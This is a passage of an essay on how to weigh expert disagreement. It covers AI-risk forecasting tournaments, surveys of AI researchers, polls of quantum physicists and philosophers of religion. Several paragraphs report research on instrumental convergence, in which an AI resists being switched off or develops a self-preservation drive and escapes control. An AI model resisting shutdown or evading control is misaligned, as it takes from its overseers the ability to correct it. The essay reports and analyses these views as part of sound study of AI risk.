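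AI specialists predicted recent progress in AI somewhat better than superforecasters and much better than the public. This is evidence of skill, though it means only that the specialists were less surprised than the others. It doesn't show that they can predict the year when machines will outperform people at everything.

### From short-term accuracy to extinction

The tournament's organisers hoped that the near-term results would show whose view of extinction to trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the two, none of them statistically significant.

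Predicting an AI system's score on a mathematics test requires a view about how fast AI improves, but extinction also depends on AI systems' goals and on politics, where skill at predicting AI progress is little help. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to AI or to the distant future.

Near-term results matter in one respect, because the danger may depend on the speed of progress. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Suppose, for simplicity, that progress must be either slow or rapid. Weighting the two estimates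 accordingly, someone who raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80% after seeing the results of 2026 should raise the overall risk from 3.6% to 8.4%. A superforecaster who badly underestimated the speed of AI progress therefore has a reason to worry more, but how much more depends on the 2% and 10% estimates, which nobody has tested.

The forecasts for smaller disasters don't follow the old division between the groups. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Events of that size are common enough in other industries to give forecasters a basis for comparison, and these forecasts can be scored by 2050.

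In July 2026 an AI system matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own test of forecasting skill. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading models, taken together, gave a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 5% from LEAP's experts. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. As with human forecasters, the only evidence of the models' skill comes from questions that resolve soon.

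Waiting until 2100 would not settle which group forecast better either. If AI causes human extinction by then, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a 97% chance that it would not, and the superforecasters gave 99.62%. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome about 1.03 times the probability that the specialists did (0.9962 ÷ 0.97), so someone who started out undecided between the two groups would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

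## Why researchers disagree

Some AI researchers expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within a few years, while others think it will never arrive. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. This disagreement may mean that nobody is an expert on these questions, but that depends on why the researchers disagree.

### The argument from disagreement

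Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. People who are experts on a question mostly get it right.
2. The question has only one right answer, so people who get it right agree with each other.
3. AI researchers disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive and what it would do.
4. Most of them must therefore be wrong, so as a group they are not experts on it.

Researchers seem to disagree less about values, such as how much risk is worth taking, than about what will happen and why. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and finds that they differ mostly about causes and predictions, not morals, though podcast guests are hardly a representative sample. Whether superintelligence will exist in 2040 has a right answer whatever anyone wants, which might not be true of questions about values.

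Researchers disagree widely, although some of the disagreement is only apparent, since two people can mean different things by AGI. Wide disagreement also means that many of them are wrong. At most one of several incompatible answers can be right, so if the most popular answer gets 30% of the votes, at least 70% of the voters are wrong.

The claim that experts mostly get it right is the weak point, because experts only have to do better than other people. Someone who picks the winner of a twenty-horse race 25% of the time is usually wrong but still worth listening to, because a random guess would be right 5% of the time. Similarly, the two groups of forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed enormously about extinction, but both predicted near-term events far better than the public did.

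### Two polls of quantum physicists

Quantum mechanics is a good test of the argument, because physicists use it with enormous success but can't agree on what it means. For *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger (2013) polled 33 people, mostly physicists, at a conference in Austria in July 2011. When asked for their favourite interpretation, 42% chose Copenhagen, the traditional view associated with Niels Bohr, and nobody chose the de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which particles always have definite positions.

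Norsen and Nelson (2013), in *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, put the same questions to 76 people at a conference in Germany in spring 2013. This time 63% chose de Broglie–Bohm and 4% chose Copenhagen. Norsen and Nelson attribute the difference to who was invited, rather than to physicists changing their minds in two years. Several organisers of the German conference were prominent supporters of de Broglie–Bohm, while Zeilinger, who organised the Austrian one, is a leading proponent of a modern version of Copenhagen.

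Physicists who disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics would still predict the same results for nearly any experiment, which an outsider couldn't do. Their disagreement is no reason to doubt that they know quantum mechanics.

The argument from disagreement does much better on another question in the same polls, which asked when a working and useful quantum computer would exist. Muehlhauser gives the answers in *Is my view contrarian?*:

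| Answer | 2011 poll | 2013 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 9% | 9% |
| 10 to 25 years | 42% | 22% |
| 25 to 50 years | 30% | 20% |
| 50 to 100 years | 0% | 21% |
| Never | 15% | 12% |

At most about 22% of the physicists in the 2013 poll can be right. The figure is approximate because they could choose more than one answer. Picking one of the five answers at random would give a 20% chance, so as a group they could hardly have done better than guessing. In a third poll with the same question, reported in *Another Survey of Foundational Attitudes Towards Quantum Mechanics* (Sommer, 2013), 10 to 25 years was again the most popular answer, but more than a fifth of respondents said never. Several wrote that they had no idea.

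This is to be expected if expertise is fractionated. The respondents had come to these conferences to discuss the meaning of quantum mechanics, but building a useful computer is largely an engineering problem. Disagreement on a question can therefore show that a group lacks expertise on it without casting doubt on the rest of what its members know. The date of HLMI looks like such a question for AI researchers.

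Some researchers can know the answer to a question even when their field disagrees widely about it. Both polls asked about Bell's theorem, which concerns what experiments on pairs of particles can rule out. In 2011, 52% thought these experiments showed that measurements nobody performs have no results. In 2013 only 3% thought so, and 74% thought the experiments showed that distant things can influence each other in some way. Norsen and Nelson found this the most surprising difference, because they see it as a dispute about which assumptions a mathematical theorem needs. Such a dispute has a correct answer, and presumably some of these physicists know it, but an outsider can't tell from the poll which ones do.

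### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers have long debated what two people should do when they have the same evidence and reason equally well but still disagree. Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule must have identical estimates if they start from the same priors, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence, and their current estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

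Different priors can keep two people far apart even if neither makes a mistake. For example, one researcher might start with a 1% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe and another with 25%. Suppose both then see the same evidence and agree that it is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first researcher's probability should rise to about 4% and the second's to about 57%.

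Strong shared evidence should bring researchers close to agreement, even if they start far apart. Suppose one researcher gives a claim about superintelligence a 1% chance of being true and another gives it 25%. If both then see evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the first should move to 99% and the second to 99.97%. So when well-informed people go on disagreeing, the evidence they share is probably not very strong. This supports a modest version of the argument from disagreement, in which an outsider should be less sure of either side but need not assume that both are ignorant.

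AI researchers don't all have the same evidence, and they may not all reason equally well. If one side knows more or has less reason to be biased, an outsider should give its view more weight.

### Unequal knowledge of the arguments

Severin Field, who also led the interviews with 25 researchers, thinks that many sceptics have not come across the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, about 10% of the 1,090 invited. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

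Their opinions formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

The second view draws on instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goals are. A system built to cure cancer and a system built to make money would both do worse if someone turned them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. Field writes in the paper's abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of this idea, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little, and 63% had never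 heard of it or had only heard of it.

People who knew the safety terms were less likely to think of AI as a tool. One of the terms was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's point that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity.

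If Field is right, the worried side has more scholastic expertise, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so they could have produced a good part of the correlation on their own.

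Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that a drive for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is a large part of instrumental convergence. 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in the theory of machine learning, yet few people would say that these respondents know nothing about machine learning. Safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the other respondents did.

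Some respondents may have had good reason to ignore the safety literature. An astronomer can reject astrology without knowing its vocabulary because astronomers know a great deal about planets that counts against it. A researcher who dismisses instrumental convergence without reading about it needs some comparable reason to think it is wrong. One possible reason is that such arguments rely more on theory than on observation. Another is that dramatic predictions about AI have a long history of failing. These are grounds for caution, but neither identifies an error in the argument.

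Field also tested whether reading the arguments changed respondents' opinions. Each respondent read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. One respondent complained that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph", which suggests that this person had followed the argument and disagreed with it. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, since people seldom give up a considered opinion that quickly.

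### Jobs and incentives

Researchers at the leading AI companies and researchers at universities see different things at work, and their employers reward different opinions. When Field and colleagues asked about automated AI research, they noticed a clear divide between the two groups. Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough to automate the work. Academics more often expected large obstacles, such as the difficulty of coming up with original ideas.

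All the company researchers took the prospect of automated AI research seriously, and they said they discussed it regularly with their managers' encouragement. Many academics had given it little thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said that academics avoid it for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

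Companies face the opposite pressures. Developers need investors, and a startup founder in the study said the large ones have to raise another $20 billion every year. The more sceptical interviewees thought this tempts companies to exaggerate. Employees who own shares would also gain if investors came to believe that superintelligence was near.

Warnings of danger can serve someone's interests as well. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides people who warn about AI into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists", by which he means company heads who would profit if regulation kept new competitors out. But Andreessen invests in AI and could lose money from regulation, so the same suspicion applies to him.

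Incentives don't fully explain the disagreement, so a layperson can still learn something about AI from the two sides' opinions. Company researchers have better evidence on some points because they work with systems that people outside the companies haven't seen. One former company researcher said that people inside remember how the objections of two and four years ago turned out to be false. This advantage may grow. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep systems that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

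Events since the interviews have supported the company researchers. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and has solved famous open problems in mathematics. It therefore makes sense to give company researchers extra weight on how soon AI will be able to do a given kind of research. Their access is much less useful for predicting what happens after full automation, which nobody has seen. Their incentives also remain a reason to discount their more dramatic claims.

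People's opinions may also influence where they choose to work. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there. If so, a company's staff would be more confident than academics even if shares and salaries had no effect on anyone's beliefs. Former employees would be a useful comparison, because they have seen the companies from the inside but have less reason to please them. The four in this study had mixed views, but four people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

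Some researchers outside academia also doubted explosive growth. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees doubted it on technical grounds, and only nine of the 25 were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked elsewhere. Field and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they found ten through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how common these opinions are, though they are good evidence of how researchers explain them.

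### Assumptions about technological change

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think knowledge of AI has little to do with the dispute. They call the camps transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. In their view, the camps differ on three questions that AI research can't answer: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, continue steadily or slow down.

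The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued about the last of these. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that a new, steeper curve then takes over, making overall progress exponential. Modis replies that growth under competition always meets limits, and that overall progress is itself one large S-curve.

The mathematics explains why they can look at the same data and both feel confirmed. A standard S-curve is

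N(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where N is the level at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the halfway point. Early on it almost coincides with the exponential curve L × e^(k(t − t₀)). The S-curve always lies below this exponential by the fraction N ÷ L. When a technology has reached 1% of its ceiling, the two curves differ by 1%, which is usually too little to measure. By the time they differ by half, the technology is already halfway to its limit.

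Someone who fits an S-curve to early data can badly misjudge the ceiling. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, a figure presented as a rough illustration. Fisher and Severini report that internet use has reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising. Exponential forecasts have the opposite weakness because they include no ceiling.

Fisher and Severini believe that transformationalists have more to prove. They argue that anyone who expects AGI soon has to assume that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows stable long-term patterns, and that progress will remain exponential. This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable, but it is weaker against someone who gives it a 30% probability. Someone who is sure that it won't come this century also needs strong assumptions.

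Some of the questions are also less philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggest. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine that outperformed everyone without truly understanding anything would qualify, even if genuine intelligence requires biology, as the philosopher John Searle and others have argued it may. Whether progress speeds up depends partly on the returns to research, which economists try to measure. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years because new ideas get harder to find. That supports the sceptics unless AI increases the amount of research faster than productivity falls, and the r in Ord's model describes which effect is larger.

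Fisher and Severini's explanation weakens the authority of both camps of AI researchers and favors neither. They want to bring in more political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology, and they blame universities for neglecting long-term questions that these scholars could have helped to answer. Consulting them would be sensible, but there is little evidence that they would forecast better. The economists and policy staff on the LEAP panel gave much the same forecasts as the computer scientists, despite knowing more about how economies and governments absorb new technology.

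### Differences in worldview

According to Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between hopeful and fearful AI researchers to temperament, and his own fear to being "mildly depressed". Similarly, 58% of physicists in the 2011 poll said that personal philosophical prejudice plays a large part in which interpretation of quantum mechanics people choose.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how far argument can overcome such differences. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion, but neither side moved the other much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Some readers suspected that the participants had never properly understood each other, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots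 of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, including safety researchers. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Both groups had to estimate the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse that leaves a tiny population or economy for at least a million years.

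The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. To move from 0.12% to 20% under Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

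The disagreement doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the other side's case. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and why safety might be technically hard, and the worried participants could explain why killing everyone would be difficult. This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. It isn't conclusive, because a person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them.

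The groups agreed about a good deal. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. They differed most about speed. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

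Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different beliefs about matters beyond AI, or different priors in Aumann's terms. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents.

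Neither worldview is clearly the more expert one. The sceptics' assumption that things change slowly helped superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon removal but misled them on AI's mathematical ability. The sceptics are right that a long argument can fail at any step, but a physicist in 1933 who habitually distrusted such arguments would have dismissed Szilard's chain reaction. Argument did not bring the two sides closer, but events may have begun to. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI about twice as much as its experts had.

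The findings may not generalise well, because the institute picked the 22 participants for their disagreement, and many of the worried ones were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study and has long supported work on AI risk. "Worldview" may also be little more than a name for whatever disagreement the other explanations leave over. Even scientists who plainly have expertise commonly fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars with opposing theories who carried out joint research. About 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

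The participants also disagreed about who the experts are. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how they would react if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, halved their estimates of the danger by 2030. The worried group considered this among the most important news they could imagine. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference.

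## Who counts as an expert on God

Most professional philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God. The majority view among experts therefore depends on which group counts as the experts. AI researchers and safety specialists differ in a similar way over the dangers of AI, but the data on religion are much better.

They come mainly from the PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. For the second survey they invited 7,685 people who teach in philosophy departments, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it or give another answer, such as agnosticism. These figures count accepting and leaning together:

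| Group | Theism | Atheism | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2009 | 14.6% | 72.8% | 12.6% |
| Philosophers of religion, 2009 | 72.3% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| Specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy, 2009 | 29.4% | 41.1% | 29.4% |
| All respondents, 2020 | 18.9% | 66.9% | 14.0% |
| Philosophers of religion, 2020 | 69.5% | about 20% | about 11% |

The rise in theism from 14.6% to 18.9% is misleading, because the 2020 survey covered many more departments. In departments like those surveyed in 2009, theism fell slightly, to 12.5%. Later surveys do confirm the gap between specialists and other philosophers. Only 47 philosophers of religion answered in 2009, but 73.1% of the 271 in one later survey were theists, as were 60.5% of the 119 in another.

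### The case for asking specialists

Feser (2009), in *trust experts*, compared the specialists' answers with those of the whole profession and noted "quite a difference". The title suggests that anyone who defers to experts about God should follow the specialists.

*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that if anyone is an expert on God, it is philosophers of religion, because they have studied the arguments for God's existence most. Philosophy is so specialised that a leading philosopher of language may never have studied them. Joshua Rasmussen, a philosopher who defends theism, reports that philosophers he met at conferences, including famous ones, knew little about these arguments unless they specialised in religion.

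Specialists in medieval philosophy are a problem for this argument. They presumably know the work of Anselm and Aquinas well, which includes some of the best-known arguments for God, yet fewer than a third of them were theists in 2009. That is about twice the share in the whole profession but far below the 70% among philosophers of religion. Knowing the arguments may make philosophers more likely to believe in God, but it doesn't seem to be enough to explain a share as high as 70%.

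In *Religious Disagreement*, Helen De Cruz, a philosopher who spent years surveying her colleagues about religion, considers how an atheist should respond to learning that thoughtful experts disagree. Her example is an atheist who is 90% confident that God doesn't exist and might reasonably drop to 70%. The atheist can't assume that God doesn't exist and conclude from this that the experts must be incompetent. The philosopher David Christensen calls the rule against this "independence". It requires people to judge an opponent's competence without relying on the reasoning that led to their own view.

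A claim about how people choose their careers satisfies Christensen's rule because it doesn't assume anything about God. When an earlier survey by De Cruz also found a theist majority, some asked whether atheists in the field should become less confident and whether outsiders should defer, according to the blog post *Quick Links* (exapologist, 2012). Philosophers mostly replied that the majority probably came from self-selection into the field, together with bias in how specialists judge the arguments.

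### Why philosophers of religion chose the subject

In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz surveyed philosophers of religion through a mailing list and several blogs, using open questions to find out how they came to the field. Of the 139 replies she analysed, 61% came from theists, 18% from atheists and 6% from agnostics. Nearly all the theists were Christians. Four Jewish philosophers and one Muslim philosopher also took part.

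When asked why they had specialised in religion, 44% of respondents mentioned their religious upbringing, their religious identity or both. About a third mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions, and a fifth mentioned their education, such as an inspiring teacher. Only ten people, all Christians, said they wanted to spread or defend a faith. The true number may be higher, because philosophers like to think they follow arguments wherever they lead and may be reluctant to admit this motive. One respondent wrote that he would "redo my sums" if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of Scripture. In total, 14% of the sample put religion before philosophy in this way, while 6.5% put philosophy first.

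So the charge of self-selection is largely true, but De Cruz thinks it gives no individual specialist a reason to change their mind. She follows the philosopher Katia Vavova, who holds that people need to revise a belief only when they have good independent reason to think its origins make it mistaken. A Christian who took up the subject because of a Christian childhood has no such reason, unless Christians are worse at philosophy than other people.

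That may be right about the individual, but it doesn't help an outsider who is counting opinions. The customers of a vegetarian restaurant may have excellent reasons for not eating meat, but an outsider can't judge how good those reasons are from the percentage of customers who are vegetarian.

*Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion* (Draper and Nichols, 2013) gives some evidence for a separate charge, that philosophers of religion are biased. Theists could consistently admit that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God while holding that stronger evidence outweighs it, but the paper observes that they almost never do. It would be surprising if all the evidence on such a hard question pointed the same way, so the lack of concessions suggests partisanship. Theists also rate arguments for God more highly than atheists do, and atheists rate arguments against God more highly than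 theists do. This is weaker evidence of bias, because fair-minded people would show the same pattern if they had formed their beliefs by judging the arguments.

De Cruz replies that specialists do change their views. Only 18% reported little or no change over their careers, while others said that their beliefs had become better grounded or less extreme. But a belief can become better grounded because someone has collected more arguments for it, which a biased person would also do. Conversions are better evidence of open-mindedness. One respondent lost his faith at university while reading David Hume's *Dialogues*, and another began as an atheist and came to think that the arguments for God were stronger.

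De Cruz worries most about how few religious views the field considers. Its members mostly compare Christianity, or a general belief in one God, with the view that nature is all there is. They rarely discuss polytheism, Jainism or Mormon doctrine. She compares them to someone who carefully chooses among three answers to a puzzle, then discovers that the book listed thirty before somebody tore out pages. That person should become less confident, however fairly they judged the three. This is a good objection to confidence in any particular creed, but it also applies to the atheist specialists, who have mostly rejected the same short list.

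### Whether theology gives anyone expertise

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins doubts that expertise on God exists. In his 2006 book *The God Delusion*, he recalls asking an Oxford astronomer a deep question about the universe. The astronomer said that the question lay beyond science and that he would have to refer him to the chaplain. Dawkins wondered why the chaplain would know more about it than the gardener or the chef.

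Dawkins's complaint is about theologians, who usually work within a religious tradition, but it also applies to philosophers of religion. Both groups have scholastic expertise, meaning they know what people have written about God, but they can't show a record of correct answers because there is no agreed way to check them. Safety specialists are in much the same position with superintelligence, except that it may eventually become clear whether some of their claims are right.

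Dawkins treats the existence of God as a scientific hypothesis, which would make scientists the relevant experts. Muehlhauser's *Is my view contrarian?* cites surveys in which 71% to 78% of physicists and astronomers did not believe in God. But physicists have no record of correct answers about God, and many of the arguments depend on questions that physics doesn't address, such as whether everything must have an explanation.

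Other proposed experts include people with no academic training. Rezkalla (2025) argues in *Experimenting with philosophy of religion* that ordinary people may be a kind of expert class on certain topics. They are presumably good judges of what believers mean by a religious idea, though this doesn't settle whether the idea is true. Some believers would trust people who have had religious experiences more than any professor. An archive in Britain holds over 6,000 reports of such experiences. However, De Cruz notes that an experience can be strong evidence for the person who had it and still be hard to pass on to anyone else.

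Reviewers of *The God Delusion* complained that Dawkins had not read enough theology. The literary critic Terry Eagleton compared him to someone who holds forth on biology after reading only a book about British birds. In December 2006 the biologist PZ Myers answered such critics with "The Courtier's Reply", a parody based on the story of the emperor who walks naked through the streets while everyone pretends to admire his clothes. Myers's courtier protests that Dawkins has not studied the learned treatises on the emperor's boots and feathered hat. Atheists have used the name ever since for the objection that a critic hasn't read the right books.

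The parody is right that a large literature can rest on a false assumption, and that someone who rejects the assumption needn't read all of it. But it assumes what Dawkins had to prove, because nobody can settle the existence of God by looking, as anyone in the story can with the emperor's clothes.

How much a critic must read depends on what the critic is arguing. Dawkins's central argument was that a God able to design the universe would have to be at least as complex as the universe, and so at least as improbable. The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied that in much classical theology God has no parts and so is not complex. A critic who knew Aquinas would have expected this reply. It may not succeed, since some theists, including Plantinga in earlier work, have rejected the doctrine that God is perfectly simple, but readers need to know about it to judge Dawkins's argument.

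Similarly, an AI researcher who says people could simply switch off a dangerous system needs to know how safety specialists answer that claim, but one who thinks nobody can forecast technology decades ahead does not need to know this.

### Muehlhauser's parallel

In *Is my view contrarian?*, Muehlhauser, an atheist who also expected AGI to turn out very badly, wanted to know whether experts disagreed with him on either subject. His reasoning about the two runs in parallel:

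1. To find out whether a view goes against expert opinion, one first has to decide who the experts are.
2. On the existence of God, the obvious experts are the academics who specialise in the arguments, and most of them are theists.
3. People who don't believe in God are unlikely to spend their careers on those arguments, so nearly all the theist specialists were theists before they knew them.
4. The specialists' majority is therefore weak evidence that the arguments for God are good.
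5. On the long-term effects of AGI, the obvious experts are the people who specialise in that subject, because most AI researchers have thought little about it.
6. People who don't think AGI is feasible soon are unlikely to make it their career, so the dates that AGI experts give may be too early.
7. Their agreement on early dates is therefore also weak evidence.

The fourth and seventh steps are implied, since Muehlhauser only says that selection effects are something to consider and worry about. The third step is too strong, because people can believe in God before they specialise and still have met the arguments first, for example in an undergraduate course.

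Muehlhauser gives another reason to distrust a majority of specialists. He writes that most scholars who specialise in Allah's existence believe that Allah is the one true God, and that most who specialise in Yahweh's existence believe the same of Yahweh. This is a poor example, because many Muslims, Jews and Christians think they worship the same God. The divinity of Jesus is a better one, since most Christian theologians affirm it and most Islamic scholars deny it. They can't both be right, so most specialists in at least one of these fields are wrong.

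He then tried replacing the specialists with scholars who study the fundamental nature of the universe, such as physicists and philosophers in general, who are mostly atheists. He admitted that this was "getting pretty ad-hoc". That caution applies to both sides, because someone who can choose the experts after seeing their answers can get whatever result they like. Muehlhauser himself stops counting when no group is obviously trustworthy, and remains quite unsure how unusual his view is.

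A commenter under the post used the parallel against safety specialists. Muehlhauser had applied the selection effect only to dates. The commenter replaced belief in God with belief in "UFAI" (unfriendly AI, whose goals conflict with human welfare). The commenter argued that people who don't believe in UFAI are unlikely to spend their careers on it, so nearly all the specialists must have believed in it before they knew the arguments. The commenter concluded that Muehlhauser shouldn't set aside the many AI researchers who don't specialise in the subject.

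Another commenter called this a false analogy. A five-year-old can believe in God without having heard any arguments, because parents teach it. Hardly any parents teach their children about unfriendly AI, and the commenter thought that people have to know the arguments to understand what the term means. A third commenter pointed to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, films in which machines turn on humanity. One reply was that films show robots with human failings such as hatred, whereas safety specialists worry about a system that would destroy people out of indifference.

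The reply about five-year-olds is good but limited. A safety specialist who changed careers after being convinced by a book about superintelligence did believe before specialising, but only after learning the arguments, unlike someone who absorbed a religion in childhood. Films may have made the idea of dangerous machines familiar, but most people who watch them don't come away expecting extinction.

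Being persuaded by reasons rather than upbringing doesn't remove the selection effect. Suppose 1,000 computer science students hear the argument that superintelligence would be dangerous, and it convinces 100 of them. If 20 of the convinced students and 9 of the other 900 become safety specialists, then 20 of the 29 specialists (69%) believe the argument, even though it convinced only 10% of the students who heard it. The share of specialists who believe the argument overstates how persuasive it is by a factor of about seven.

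### How strong the selection would have to be

The PhilPapers figures make it possible to work out how much likelier theists would have to be to specialise in religion if selection explained the whole majority. Let T mean that a philosopher is a theist and S that the philosopher specialises in religion. If studying the subject changes nobody's mind, Bayes' rule gives

P(T | S) ÷ P(not T | S) = [P(T) ÷ P(not T)] × [P(S | T) ÷ P(S | not T)]

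The left side is the odds of theism among specialists. The first bracket is the odds of theism in the whole profession, and the second is a theist's probability of specialising divided by a non-theist's. In 2020 the specialists' odds were 69.5 ÷ 30.5, or 2.28, and the profession's were 18.9 ÷ 81.1, or 0.233. Dividing the specialists' odds by the profession's gives about 9.8 for the second bracket.

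In a hypothetical profession of 10,000 philosophers with these percentages, 800 of whom specialise in religion, 556 of the 1,890 theists (29%) would be specialists, compared with 244 of the 8,110 others (3%). Theists would therefore be 9.8 times as likely as the others to specialise in religion. The number 800 is made up, but the ratio doesn't depend on it.

A tenfold difference is large but believable. Someone who thinks that God created the world has an obvious reason to study the question, while many atheists consider it closed. Other specialties offer a comparison. The ratios below divide the odds among specialists by the odds among other philosophers, leaving out people who gave some other answer, so the figure for God is higher than 9.8:

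| View | Specialists who hold it | Other philosophers who hold it | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | 77.8% | 17.0% | 17 |
| Race is a social category | 96.2% | 71.5% | 10 |
| Aesthetic value is objective | 75.0% | 52.6% | 2.7 |
| The mind is physical | 66.6% | 60.8% | 1.3 |

The two largest ratios are for God and race, subjects on which many people have strong opinions before they study philosophy. We would expect this if prior belief draws people into a specialty. If study were the main cause, it would have to change people's views far more on God and race than on beauty or the mind, which is possible but less likely.

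De Cruz also asked about changes of belief, which provides a check on the assumption that study changes no minds. Of the 85 theists in the sample, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics, and of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. Going by these answers, 23 of the 118 people had changed their minds, but the number of believers fell only from 86 to 85.

Each side can cite these numbers in its favour. An atheist can say that 36% of the nonbelievers are former believers, while only 13% of the theists are former nonbelievers. A theist can say that 11 of the 32 people who began as nonbelievers (34%) became theists, while only 12 of the 86 who began as believers (14%) lost their faith. Both calculations are correct. De Cruz emphasises the first, in which the figure for atheists is higher mainly because many more people began as believers than as nonbelievers.

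Neither is good evidence about the quality of the arguments. An atheist who chooses to specialise in religion may be unusually open to it, and a believer who loses faith may leave the field and never see the survey. Many respondents also changed their minds as students, before they were specialists. Still, the near balance suggests that selection accounts for most of the theist majority and that studying the arguments adds little to it.

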